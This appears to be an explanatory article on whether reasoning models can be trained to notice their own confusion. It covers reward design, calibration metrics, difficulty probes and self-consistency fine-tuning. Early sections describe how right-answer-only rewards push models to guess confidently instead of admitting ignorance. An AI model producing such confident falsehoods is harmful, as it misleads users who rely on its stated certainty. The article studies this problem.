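# Training reasoning models to notice their own confusion, and whether it improves self-monitoring

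## What it means for a reasoning model to notice its own confusion

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers usually make one by further training a model that already predicts text, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The reasoning, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words. Writing it lets the model check a step or drop an approach that isn't working.

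Noticing confusion at the right moment requires self-monitoring, which means a model can tell from its own processing whether it is right, wrong or lost. Researchers have tried to train reasoning models to do this by teaching them to attach a probability to an answer, predict their own success, or catch their own mistakes midway. Some of this training works, in that more of the answers the models doubt are in fact wrong. It is harder to establish whether the models have learned to detect something about their own state or only which questions tend to be hard.

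### A reward for right answers only

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in detail how it trained a reasoning model. The company started with a text-predicting model and gave it mathematics, coding and logic questions with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared each final answer with the known solution, or a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct attempt and another for putting its reasoning between the designated tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

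The algorithm then scored each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its "advantage" was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training made attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and count only the reward for correctness. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" is one of the others. It gets −0.58, exactly like a confident wrong answer. On a question that the model never gets right, all 16 rewards are zero and so is every advantage, which means that an honest admission earns nothing there either.

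The method works very well for producing right answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model DeepSeek trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its traces grew longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. In one trace, an intermediate version stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over the problem step by step. Nobody had trained it on examples of this. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, but kept the rule-based reward for reasoning questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes rewards of this type as common in training language models.

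The reward encourages an unsure model to guess. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for tests that mark every response right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. Whatever the test-taker believes, one of the finitely many plausible answers must be correct, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being correct and therefore a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper is about the benchmarks that developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward.

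If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, answering with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points, and 90% for nine points. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so always guessing maximizes the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues also measured how abstaining when unsure affects a model's score. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This crude check reduced both errors and accuracy in every model. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would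 reject the check. But when errors carried a one-point penalty, the models scored higher with the check than without it. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

### Monitoring, control and the practice of noticing

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition, and they usually divide it into monitoring and control. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* describes a scheme that Nelson and Narens proposed in 1990, in which cognition has two levels. The object level carries out the task, and the meta level keeps a continually updated model of the object level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta level, and control sends corrections back down. *When to look at maps in navigation* gives a standard example from research on learning, in which students judge which items are difficult (monitoring) and spend more time on them (control).

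Either monitoring or control can fail while the other works. A student who knows they haven't understood a chapter but closes the book anyway has monitored well and controlled badly. If they instead reread every chapter three times, whether or not they understood it, they are using plenty of control with little monitoring. Similarly, a reasoning model's trace full of "wait" and "let me double-check" is evidence of control, but it is weak evidence of monitoring unless those phrases appear more often where the reasoning has gone wrong.

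"Noticing confusion" is one kind of monitoring, and the name comes from a community of people who try to train it in themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described it in a 2007 essay, *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. Someone in an online chatroom reported that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had said it was nothing. Yudkowsky found this odd, because he had read that ambulance crews always take such patients to hospital for fear of lawsuits. But he remembered that doctors had often stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and he replied that if the paramedics had seen no danger, there was none. It turned out that the friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky faulted himself for explaining away his sense that the explanation was "still a little forced", when he should have taken it as a sign that either his picture of the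 world or the story was false.

Later writers turned this into exercises. *Scaffolding for "Noticing Metacognition"* defines confusion as the state of not having a model of a situation. A person can be in that state while believing that all is well, and noticing confusion means becoming aware of it. The essay lists seven states to watch for, including surprise, a nagging sense of being off track, and being stuck, and pairs each with an action. The suggested action for confusion is to write down what it is about and, if it matters, treat it as a puzzle of its own. For being stuck, it is to list other ways of attacking the problem. Beginners practise on puzzle games, at first only making a tally mark whenever they notice one of the states. They add the actions once noticing comes easily.

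A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people remember the times when they ignored a bad feeling that proved right, and forget the times when the feeling was wrong. This objection matters just as much for machines. A vague unease is worth attending to only if it comes more often with errors than without them, and finding that out requires counting cases instead of relying on anecdotes. The exercises' creator tried to keep count for one of the seven states, the thrill of a promising insight, and estimates that it leads to something useful perhaps 10% to 30% of the time.

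### The case for giving models such skills

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys a fast-growing body of work that tries to build these abilities into language models. The hoped-for benefits are mostly practical. A model that can detect when its approach is failing could change course or ask for help, and would waste less computation. A medical system could report that the evidence conflicts and pass the case to a clinician instead of issuing a confident guess. Liu and colleagues also expect fewer hallucinations (fluent, confident falsehoods), and raise the possibility that people could learn about a model's beliefs and goals by asking it. That last benefit depends most on the reports being true self-reports. A model that had merely learned where people tend to be unsure could still be useful to a clinician, but its answers about its own goals would be of very little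 use.

In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) add that noticing confusion matters to users, who rely heavily on verbal signs of doubt when deciding how far to trust a model. Models seldom give these signs, perhaps partly because they are trained on human preferences and people tend to prefer answers without hedges. Steyvers and Peters also suggest that a model with a good sense of the gaps in its knowledge might eventually choose better what to learn next, just as the sense of not knowing directs people's curiosity and study.

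Researchers do not agree on what the skill is. Liu and colleagues note that papers often use "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. An external program can force a model to revise every answer three times, which may raise the score even if the model cannot tell which answers needed revising.

### Measuring whether confidence tracks error

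The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones is to have it state a probability with each answer, called a confidence report, and compare the reports with the results. This comparison measures two separate things, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so three quarters of the answers given at 75% should be correct. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call sensitivity, is giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

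Three measures recur in the research, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the usual formulas. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

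Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the number of answers overall. Zero is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a right answer picked at random has a higher stated confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

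$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i - \text{outcome}_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination push it up.

Take three imaginary models that each answer ten questions and get seven right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 90% on the seven right answers, 40% on the three wrong ones | 0.19 | 1 | 0.055 |
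| Model C | 100% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% of its answers are right. Yet its reports are useless for finding its three errors, because all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. Model B gives its right answers 90% confidence and its wrong ones 40%, so it is off by 10 points on the right answers and 40 points on the wrong ones, for an ECE of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. But the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs, so rechecking the low-confidence answers will find every mistake. B's fault is also easier to repair. Someone who has seen enough of its record can read 90% as "right" and 40% as "wrong", but relabelling A's constant 70% can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

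A low ECE by itself is poor evidence of self-monitoring, because a model can achieve it by learning its average score in a subject and stating that score as its confidence on every question.

An answer-only reward can produce something very close to Model C. Damani and colleagues used such a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Afterwards they asked it for its confidence as well as its answers. It was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The ECE and Brier score both equal the error rate, as they would for a model that states about 100% confidence every time. The same pattern appeared on six other sets of questions, where accuracy was about 54% and both error measures were 0.46. Before training, the model's ECE on the original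 task was worse, at 0.53, so by that measure calibration improved. That improvement is not a sign of self-monitoring, because it came from the model getting more questions right, which brought its accuracy closer to the high confidence it stated.

The reward did not depend on the confidence reports, so unsurprisingly they carried no information. Damani and colleagues later added a Brier term to the reward, one of several attempts to give models an incentive to report their confidence honestly.

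### Reading oneself or recognising hard questions

Suppose such training produces a model like B, which marks exactly its wrong answers as doubtful. Its AUROC of 1 would fit two quite different accounts of what it learned.

When a model reports low confidence, it may have detected something about its own state, such as weak recall of a fact or two lines of reasoning that led to different results. Or it may have learned where people, or language models in general, go wrong, and recognised a question of that type. This second kind of knowledge is easy to acquire. Kalai and colleagues show that text-predicting models are bound to make errors on arbitrary facts that appear only once in their training data, such as the birthdays of obscure people, while they rarely miss the capitals of countries. Anyone could write the rule "low confidence on obscure birthdays, high confidence on capitals" without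 looking inside any model, and it would achieve a respectable AUROC on a mixed quiz.

The two accounts predict much the same behaviour on ordinary questions. Their predictions differ when a model's strengths and weaknesses are atypical, as when it happens to know an obscure birthday or gets an easy sum wrong. They also differ when the model changes. If a developer teaches it a thousand obscure birthdays, its reported confidence about those birthdays should rise if the reports are based on its own state, but stay low if they are based on question type. For anyone who wants to rely on the reports, these cases matter most, because a separate program that sees only the question can already flag the typically hard ones.

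Steyvers and Peters draw a similar distinction between metacognition, which concerns one's own mind, and theory of mind, which concerns the minds of others. Only metacognition is supposed to involve privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outsider lacks. They report that language models are worse than people at keeping the two apart. When models interpret another speaker's uncertain statement, they tend to confuse the speaker's belief with their own.

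*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, by a writer under the name GradientDissenter, gives a general reason to expect that a model's expressions of doubt are imitation rather than self-observation. When training calls for a sentence about an inner state, the target is almost always what the person or language model that wrote the training text would have said, regardless of what the model in training could observe in itself. A model could therefore learn to write "I'm not certain, but..." wherever a human author would, with no connection to its own chances of being right. It might even have some ability to observe itself and learn never to use it when asked. GradientDissenter's example is counting tokens, the word fragments in which a model receives text. Models answer wrongly when asked how many tokens a sentence contains, although the number is plausibly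 available to them. This example is weaker than the general argument. A commenter doubts that training would lead a model to keep an exact count, and points out that people are unaware of the blind spot in their own visual field.

GradientDissenter also gives the main reply, which is that reinforcement learning rewards results rather than a match to anybody's text. If observing its own state improves a model's results, training will strengthen the habit. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question could detect this and write it in its trace, which would keep it from inventing an answer. Detecting ignorance as it arises may also be more efficient than memorising, for every possible question, whether the answer is known.

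The reply is a good one, but how widely it applies depends on the reward. The example fails if only right answers are rewarded, because admitting ignorance at the end earns the same zero as inventing an answer. That reward can still strengthen monitoring that leads to a better answer, such as abandoning a wrong line of reasoning in time to find the right one, as DeepSeek's model seemed to do with its nested square roots. Even then, the model may not need any insight into its own state. The error is written in the reasoning trace, so a model that rereads the trace can spot it as it would spot an error in someone else's work.

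Rewarding accurate doubt removes the first difficulty but leaves another. A model can earn the reward by using any signal that predicts failure, and the wording of the question is always available as one. GradientDissenter expects some models to learn only to flag the kinds of question that training taught them they could not answer, without being able to consult their own knowledge more generally.

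## What a confidence report can be based on

A question can be hard for people, hard for language models in general, or hard for one particular model. A well-placed "I'm not sure" can be based on any of these three kinds of difficulty, and they often differ. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models the questions from the American medical licensing exam. Of the third that medical students found hardest, more than nine in ten models answered 70% correctly. Individual models also have odd weaknesses. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which compares models on mathematics problems in many languages, an open model called Apertus-70B got 23% of the English problems right, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the features of English.

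A confidence report based on how hard questions are for humans would show unwarranted doubt about those medical questions, and one based on what is hard for most models would not reflect Apertus's trouble with English.

### From test results to difficulty scores

The simplest measure of human difficulty is the share of test-takers who get a question wrong. It misleads when different people take different questions, because a question that only strong students attempted will look easier than it is. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, corrects for this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, and sets the probability of a right answer at

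$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\beta_i)}}$$

In the Rasch model, a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% probability of answering it correctly. The probability is 73% if the test-taker's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. If everyone answers every question, the model ranks the questions exactly as a count of wrong answers would, so the correction matters only when test-takers answer different sets of questions.

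The formula works equally well when the test-takers are language models, and it then measures the difficulty that models share. Li and colleagues fitted it to their 21 models' results on four exams and compared the resulting ranking of questions with the students' ranking. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.3 on two tests of English and 0.39 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test. The medical figure is low partly because more than nine in ten of the models solved three quarters of all the medical questions, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank.

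The Rasch model has no term for a particular test-taker on a particular question. If a weak student happens to have read about a rare disease the night before, the model treats the right answer as luck. One can add the missing term by hand:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \theta_m - \beta_i + \delta_{m,i}$$

Here $\delta_{m,i}$ is how much better or worse this test-taker does on this question than ability and shared difficulty predict. It is nearly impossible to measure in a student, who will remember the question the second time. A language model can attempt the question from scratch many times, and the share of attempts that fail is the question's model difficulty. Suppose the formula predicts that a model will be right 80% of the time, but it succeeds in only 2 of 50 attempts. Then $\delta$ is about −4.6, which means the question is much harder for this model than for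 most models of its ability.

A model's success rate on a question is an average over attempts. If the model gets the question right half the time, 50% is the best forecast anyone can make before it starts to answer. A confidence report given afterwards can be more accurate if it depends on how that attempt went.

### How much belongs to one model

The part peculiar to one model may be small. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' accuracy across exam subjects and asked how well the average of the other models predicts each one. They correlated the two, which gives a figure $r$. Even for identical models $r$ would fall short of 1, because every measured accuracy contains some noise. So they also estimated a noise ceiling $c$, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, and took the peculiar share of the variation to be

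$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

With a ceiling of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.83, for example, the peculiar share is about 5%. Blandfort and Pawar found that the other models' average predicted a model's results at 0.83, and they put the peculiar share at about 4%. When a model saw the exact questions and predicted its own success rate, the correlation was only 0.43, and it was almost the same (0.40) when the question was about "capable AI agents in general".

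But averages over whole subjects hide differences between models. Two models with equal scores in medicine may each know diseases that the other doesn't. The language comparison suggests that such differences exist and are hard to see from outside. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, the features of a language explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models departed from that average.

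Showing that a model has self-knowledge is therefore difficult for two reasons. Question difficulty is so similar across models that an outside observer can predict one model's results well just from how other models did. And where a model differs from the others, it takes many questions and many attempts to show that the difference isn't noise.

### What a probe can find before the model answers

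A confidence report can draw only on information that the model has. To find out what information is there, researchers use probes. As a model processes a question, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activations. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, describe the basic recipe. Take the activations $h$ at the last token of the question and predict a difficulty score as a weighted sum of them:

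$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}h + b$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the average squared gap between the predicted and known difficulty over a set of example questions. The language model itself does not change. The probe is then tested on questions it hasn't seen. It predicts human difficulty if the known difficulties come from human test results, and model difficulty if they come from the model's own success rates. A good score means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it when asked how confident it is.

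Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained such probes on 60 models. They took the activations between the end of the question and the first word of the answer, tried every layer, and kept the best. For human difficulty, they used the AMC, a set of American mathematics contests for school students, with scores from item response theory. The best probe's ranking of these problems had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. The best correlation was 0.81 on programming contests, also scored from human results, but only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems scored from language models' results.

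Model size made little difference to the AMC result. A coding model with half a billion parameters reached 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the best 70-billion-parameter model. A model therefore doesn't need to be good at contest mathematics to have whatever these probes pick up.

Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode how hard a question is for humans better than how hard it is for models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human and model difficulty scores are for different questions. The GSM8K scores also come from a public leaderboard, so they measure how hard a question is for models in general, not for the model being probed.

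The same problem affects their most striking result. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, and fitted new probes at every step. As the model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 64.7% to 76.2%, the human-difficulty probes held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their strength in the early and middle layers. After they subtracted the general trend, checkpoints with stronger human-difficulty probes still had higher accuracy, while those with stronger GSM8K probes had slightly lower accuracy.

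The GSM8K scores measure how hard other models found the problems, and training may have made this model less like them. The model could still track its own difficulty perfectly without these probes showing it, so the result doesn't establish that it got worse at this while learning what confuses people. The result also rests mainly on one training run of one small model.

### The same questions for people and models

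In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed the mismatch by using AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty. They measured each model's own success rate over repeated attempts. They trained the probes on 640 problems, set some aside for choosing the best layer, and tested on 2,975 more. The probes still recovered human difficulty better than the model's own success rate, at 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64.

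The lowest figures came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. The correlation for its own success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations before it starts.

To help interpret both numbers, the researchers built a baseline that uses no language model. They gave a similar weighted-sum predictor only the words of each question, with more weight on words that are rare in the other questions (a method called TF-IDF).

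| GPT-OSS-20B on AMC problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (majority of five attempts) | 60% | 78% | 84% |
| Human difficulty: probe, correlation | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: words only, correlation | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate: probe, correlation | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate: words only, correlation | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own majority-vote success: probe, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
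| Own majority-vote success: words only, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

For human difficulty, word frequencies alone reach 0.72 to 0.74 across the models, while a plain word count reaches only 0.15. Much of what makes a contest problem hard for students is evidently reflected in its vocabulary, not its length. The activations add about 0.1 to the word-frequency result, and they do seem to carry some information beyond vocabulary. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), difficulty probes trained on questions in one language also ranked questions well in unrelated languages, where the words differ. However, numbers and formulas look much the same in any language, so the transfer doesn't rule out surface cues entirely.

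The baseline is even more useful for explaining why the probe's correlation falls by 0.18, from 0.58 to 0.40. The words-only correlation falls by 0.17 over the same range, and a change in the model's activations can't explain that drop because the words-only method doesn't use them. Most of the probe's fall must therefore come from a change in what the probes have to predict.

One such change is that the model fails less often. It solves 84% of the problems at the high setting, and each problem's success rate is measured from only five attempts. If the model would solve a problem 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of solving it in all five attempts. For a problem it would solve 99% of the time, the chance is 95%. Two such problems will often tie, and no predictor can rank tied problems. A noise ceiling like the one Blandfort and Pawar computed would show how much of the drop is unavoidable.

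AUROC is less sensitive to the number of failures, so it gives a partial check. On the AMC problems it falls too, from 0.79 to 0.69, and with close to 500 failures left at the high setting, the fall is unlikely to be chance. The words-only baseline falls by about two thirds as much. On MATH, another large set of competition problems, the probe's AUROC doesn't fall (0.85 at the low setting, 0.86 at the high one). The headline figure, an average over three other test sets that falls from 0.78 to 0.64, deserves little weight because one of the three is the 2025 AIME. The model solved 28 of its 30 problems at the high setting, so the AUROC there depends on where the probe ranked two failures. Without the AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

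Some real loss of predictability on the AMC probably remains. A plausible reason is that longer reasoning corrects the errors that were predictable from the question, such as those on a type of problem the model usually gets wrong in a short attempt. The remaining errors would then depend more on what happens during the reasoning, and no probe on the question alone could predict them.

The probe for GPT-OSS-20B's own success nevertheless detects more than human difficulty. At all three settings, it predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. As reasoning grew longer, the correlation between the probe's ranking of the problems and the human ranking also fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe could still be detecting what most models find hard, since human results are a weak test of that obvious alternative.

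GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning traces for problems that students found hard, even when it solved those problems reliably. A model that based its confidence on the length of its trace would therefore be less confident on problems that are hard for students, including ones it can solve reliably.

There is some evidence that difficulty information affects what models do, but the results are inconsistent. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's direction. Shifting them towards "easy" made the model's answers shorter and more accurate, while shifting them towards "hard" made the answers longer. Lee and colleagues instead adjusted the parts of models that responded most to difficulty. Compared with control adjustments, pushing towards "hard" lengthened the answers of a Llama model but shortened those of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. None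 of these experiments included confidence reports.

### What models report when asked

A model's own reports may leave out information that a probe can extract from its activations. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with the model's own reports. They called a question easy for a model if it answered correctly in all three attempts, and hard otherwise. They trained a small network to predict the quality of the final answer from the model's activations, and took its prediction before the model had written anything. On three sets of questions that combine text and images, this network separated easy questions from hard ones with an AUROC of roughly 0.86 to 0.94. Asking the models themselves in a prompt gave 0.50 to 0.60, little better than chance.

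The network had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the models received only an instruction. It may also have learned which topics or types of picture the models often get wrong. But the size of the gap suggests that models' reports omit a lot of usable information, which is a good reason to expect that training could help.

Li and colleagues got a bleaker result when they instead asked their 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from the four exams and compared the ratings with real students' results. The average correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, at 0.44, while GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The ratings bunched towards the easy end and agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

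Li and colleagues then used the same ratings to predict each model's own errors, since a model might rate questions as harder in areas where it lacks knowledge. The average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67. The researchers write that the models fail to predict their own limitations, and call this "metacognitive blindness."

That goes well beyond what the prompts asked. They had the model rate an exam question's difficulty on a scale that reflects student results, and they supplied the correct answer. None asked whether the model would get the question right. A model with perfect knowledge of both students and itself should rate a medical question as hard if half the students miss it, even if the model can answer it easily. Its ratings would then predict its own errors poorly to the extent that its errors differ from the students', and on the medical exam they differ a great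 deal. Supplying the answer also removes the most direct sign that the model is struggling, which is failing to find an answer.

So the AUROC of 0.56 shows that ratings of student difficulty are a bad substitute for confidence reports, but it shows very little about self-monitoring. The correlation of 0.28 is more informative because it suggests that untrained models are also bad at stating how difficult problems are for humans. Yet probes trained on a few hundred labelled problems recover human difficulty from activations at above 0.8, at least on contest mathematics. A model that learned to state this information could give reports that look thoughtful but mostly describe how hard the problems are for students.

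Two later studies came closer to asking about the model itself. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10 without solving them. Accuracy was 67% on each of the two quarters of tasks rated easiest, 59% on the third quarter, and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. The models could identify the tasks they were most likely to fail, but their ratings did little to separate the rest by difficulty. Because the models were rating the tasks, the results don't show whether they were judging difficulty for themselves or for anyone attempting them.

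In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves on several scales, including confidence, effort and ability. Effort and ability ratings often predicted which answers were wrong better than confidence ratings did. To check whether the self-ratings only reflected question difficulty, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how hard each question would be for a typical language model and, separately, for a college graduate. They then tested whether the self-ratings still predicted errors among questions with similar difficulty ratings.

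They did for most of the models on ordinary tasks. On hard tasks, effort remained a significant predictor for only six of the twelve models after controlling for both difficulty ratings. Confidence remained significant for six after controlling for difficulty for a language model, and ability remained significant for a majority throughout.

This is the right kind of comparison, and it favours the view that self-ratings contain more than general difficulty, but the control is a problem. If models' difficulty ratings match real student results as loosely as Li and colleagues found, one model's ratings will miss much of the actual difficulty, and a self-rating can look informative just by reflecting what they missed. Difficulty measured from real students' results and many models' attempts would be a much stricter control.

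### Why the choice is not between introspection and human difficulty

The simplest concern about a model trained to express doubt is that it has learned to predict what would confuse a person, but this is becoming easier to rule out for strong reasoning models. On the medical exam, students' results have little to do with which questions models get wrong, and on the AMC, the link between human difficulty and GPT-OSS-20B's predicted success weakened as it reasoned longer. If such a model's reports track its errors closely, human difficulty can't be the main reason. Ruling out human difficulty alone is therefore an easy test for a study to pass, and it gets easier as models improve.

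A more serious alternative explanation is that confidence reports reflect which questions are hard for language models in general, since this predicts a model's errors far better. A model could learn which questions these are without any access to its own internal states. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models acquire a general picture of AI assistants from their training text. Reports based on that picture would describe language models in general, and would be accurate about a particular model mainly because it is typical.

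Showing that a report is specific to one model still doesn't establish introspection. Suppose a developer trains Apertus on a few thousand of its own graded answers, and it learns to report low confidence whenever a problem is in English. The reports would be correct and would fit Apertus better than any other model. But they could come from a memorised rule about itself, just as a person may know from old school reports that they are bad at spelling. Like the rule about obscure birthdays, this one would be out of date once the model improved.

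Having a model attempt a single question many times is a better way to test whether its confidence reports draw on the attempt itself than giving it a larger set of questions. Suppose the model gets the question right in half its attempts. The question's difficulty for humans, its difficulty for other models, and the model's own record on it are the same for every attempt. If the model reports higher confidence after successful attempts than after failed ones, its reports must draw on the attempts themselves. However, an observer could also see some of the differences between attempts by reading the reasoning traces.

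## Training a model to report the statistics of its own answers

Asking a model the same question ten times shows how reliably it answers that question. The results are specific to that model, so several research groups have used them as a training target. They measure how often the model's answers agree, or how often they are right, and train the model to state that frequency in a single attempt.

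Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started this line of work at Anthropic with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The models predicted this well on familiar kinds of question and generalized partly to new kinds, where their predictions were poorly calibrated.

### From ten answers to one number

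Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a four-step method that needs only a model's text output. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on three sets of questions: GSM8K's arithmetic problems, TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, and MMLU-PRO's university-level multiple-choice questions, most of which have ten options.

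1. The model answers each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. The researchers compute the question's self-consistency $s$, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. If six of the ten agree, $s$ is 0.6. In TriviaQA the same answer can appear in different words, so another model first groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. They convert $s$ into $a(s)$, the share of all questions with that self-consistency on which the most common answer is right. In their example from MMLU-PRO, eight matching answers out of ten correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35.
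4. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example texts. Each example pairs a question with the model's own most common answer and the target confidence $a(s)$, plus or minus a small random amount.

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, but it is needed only to prepare the training data. After training, the model states its confidence along with a single answer. The random amount in the last step affected only how varied the reports were. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values when trained with it and 12 when trained without it, with no measurable change in calibration or discrimination.

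This recipe uses the answer key only to build the conversion table $a(s)$, which has about ten entries for each set of questions. The training examples show how much the model's answers to each question vary, but not which questions it got wrong.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results on new questions from the set it was fine-tuned on. The middle column shows how well the self-consistency of ten sampled answers predicts whether the most common one is right.

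| | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of self-consistency | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 21% | 21% |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 49% | 50% |

An accuracy of 21% on primary-school arithmetic is surprisingly low for a 2025 model, for two reasons. The model had to answer with only a number, so it could not work the problem out in writing. The researchers also discarded many questions on which all ten answers agreed, because these would otherwise have dominated the data, and the remaining questions were harder. Before this selection, the model's most common answer was right on 46% of the arithmetic problems.

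The selection makes the fall in ECE look more dramatic than it is. On GSM8K, the untrained model stated an average confidence of about 96% but was right 21% of the time. Stating 21% on every question would have closed nearly all of that gap. The rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76, with accuracy unchanged, is much better evidence of improvement. After training, one stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as ten sampled answers did.

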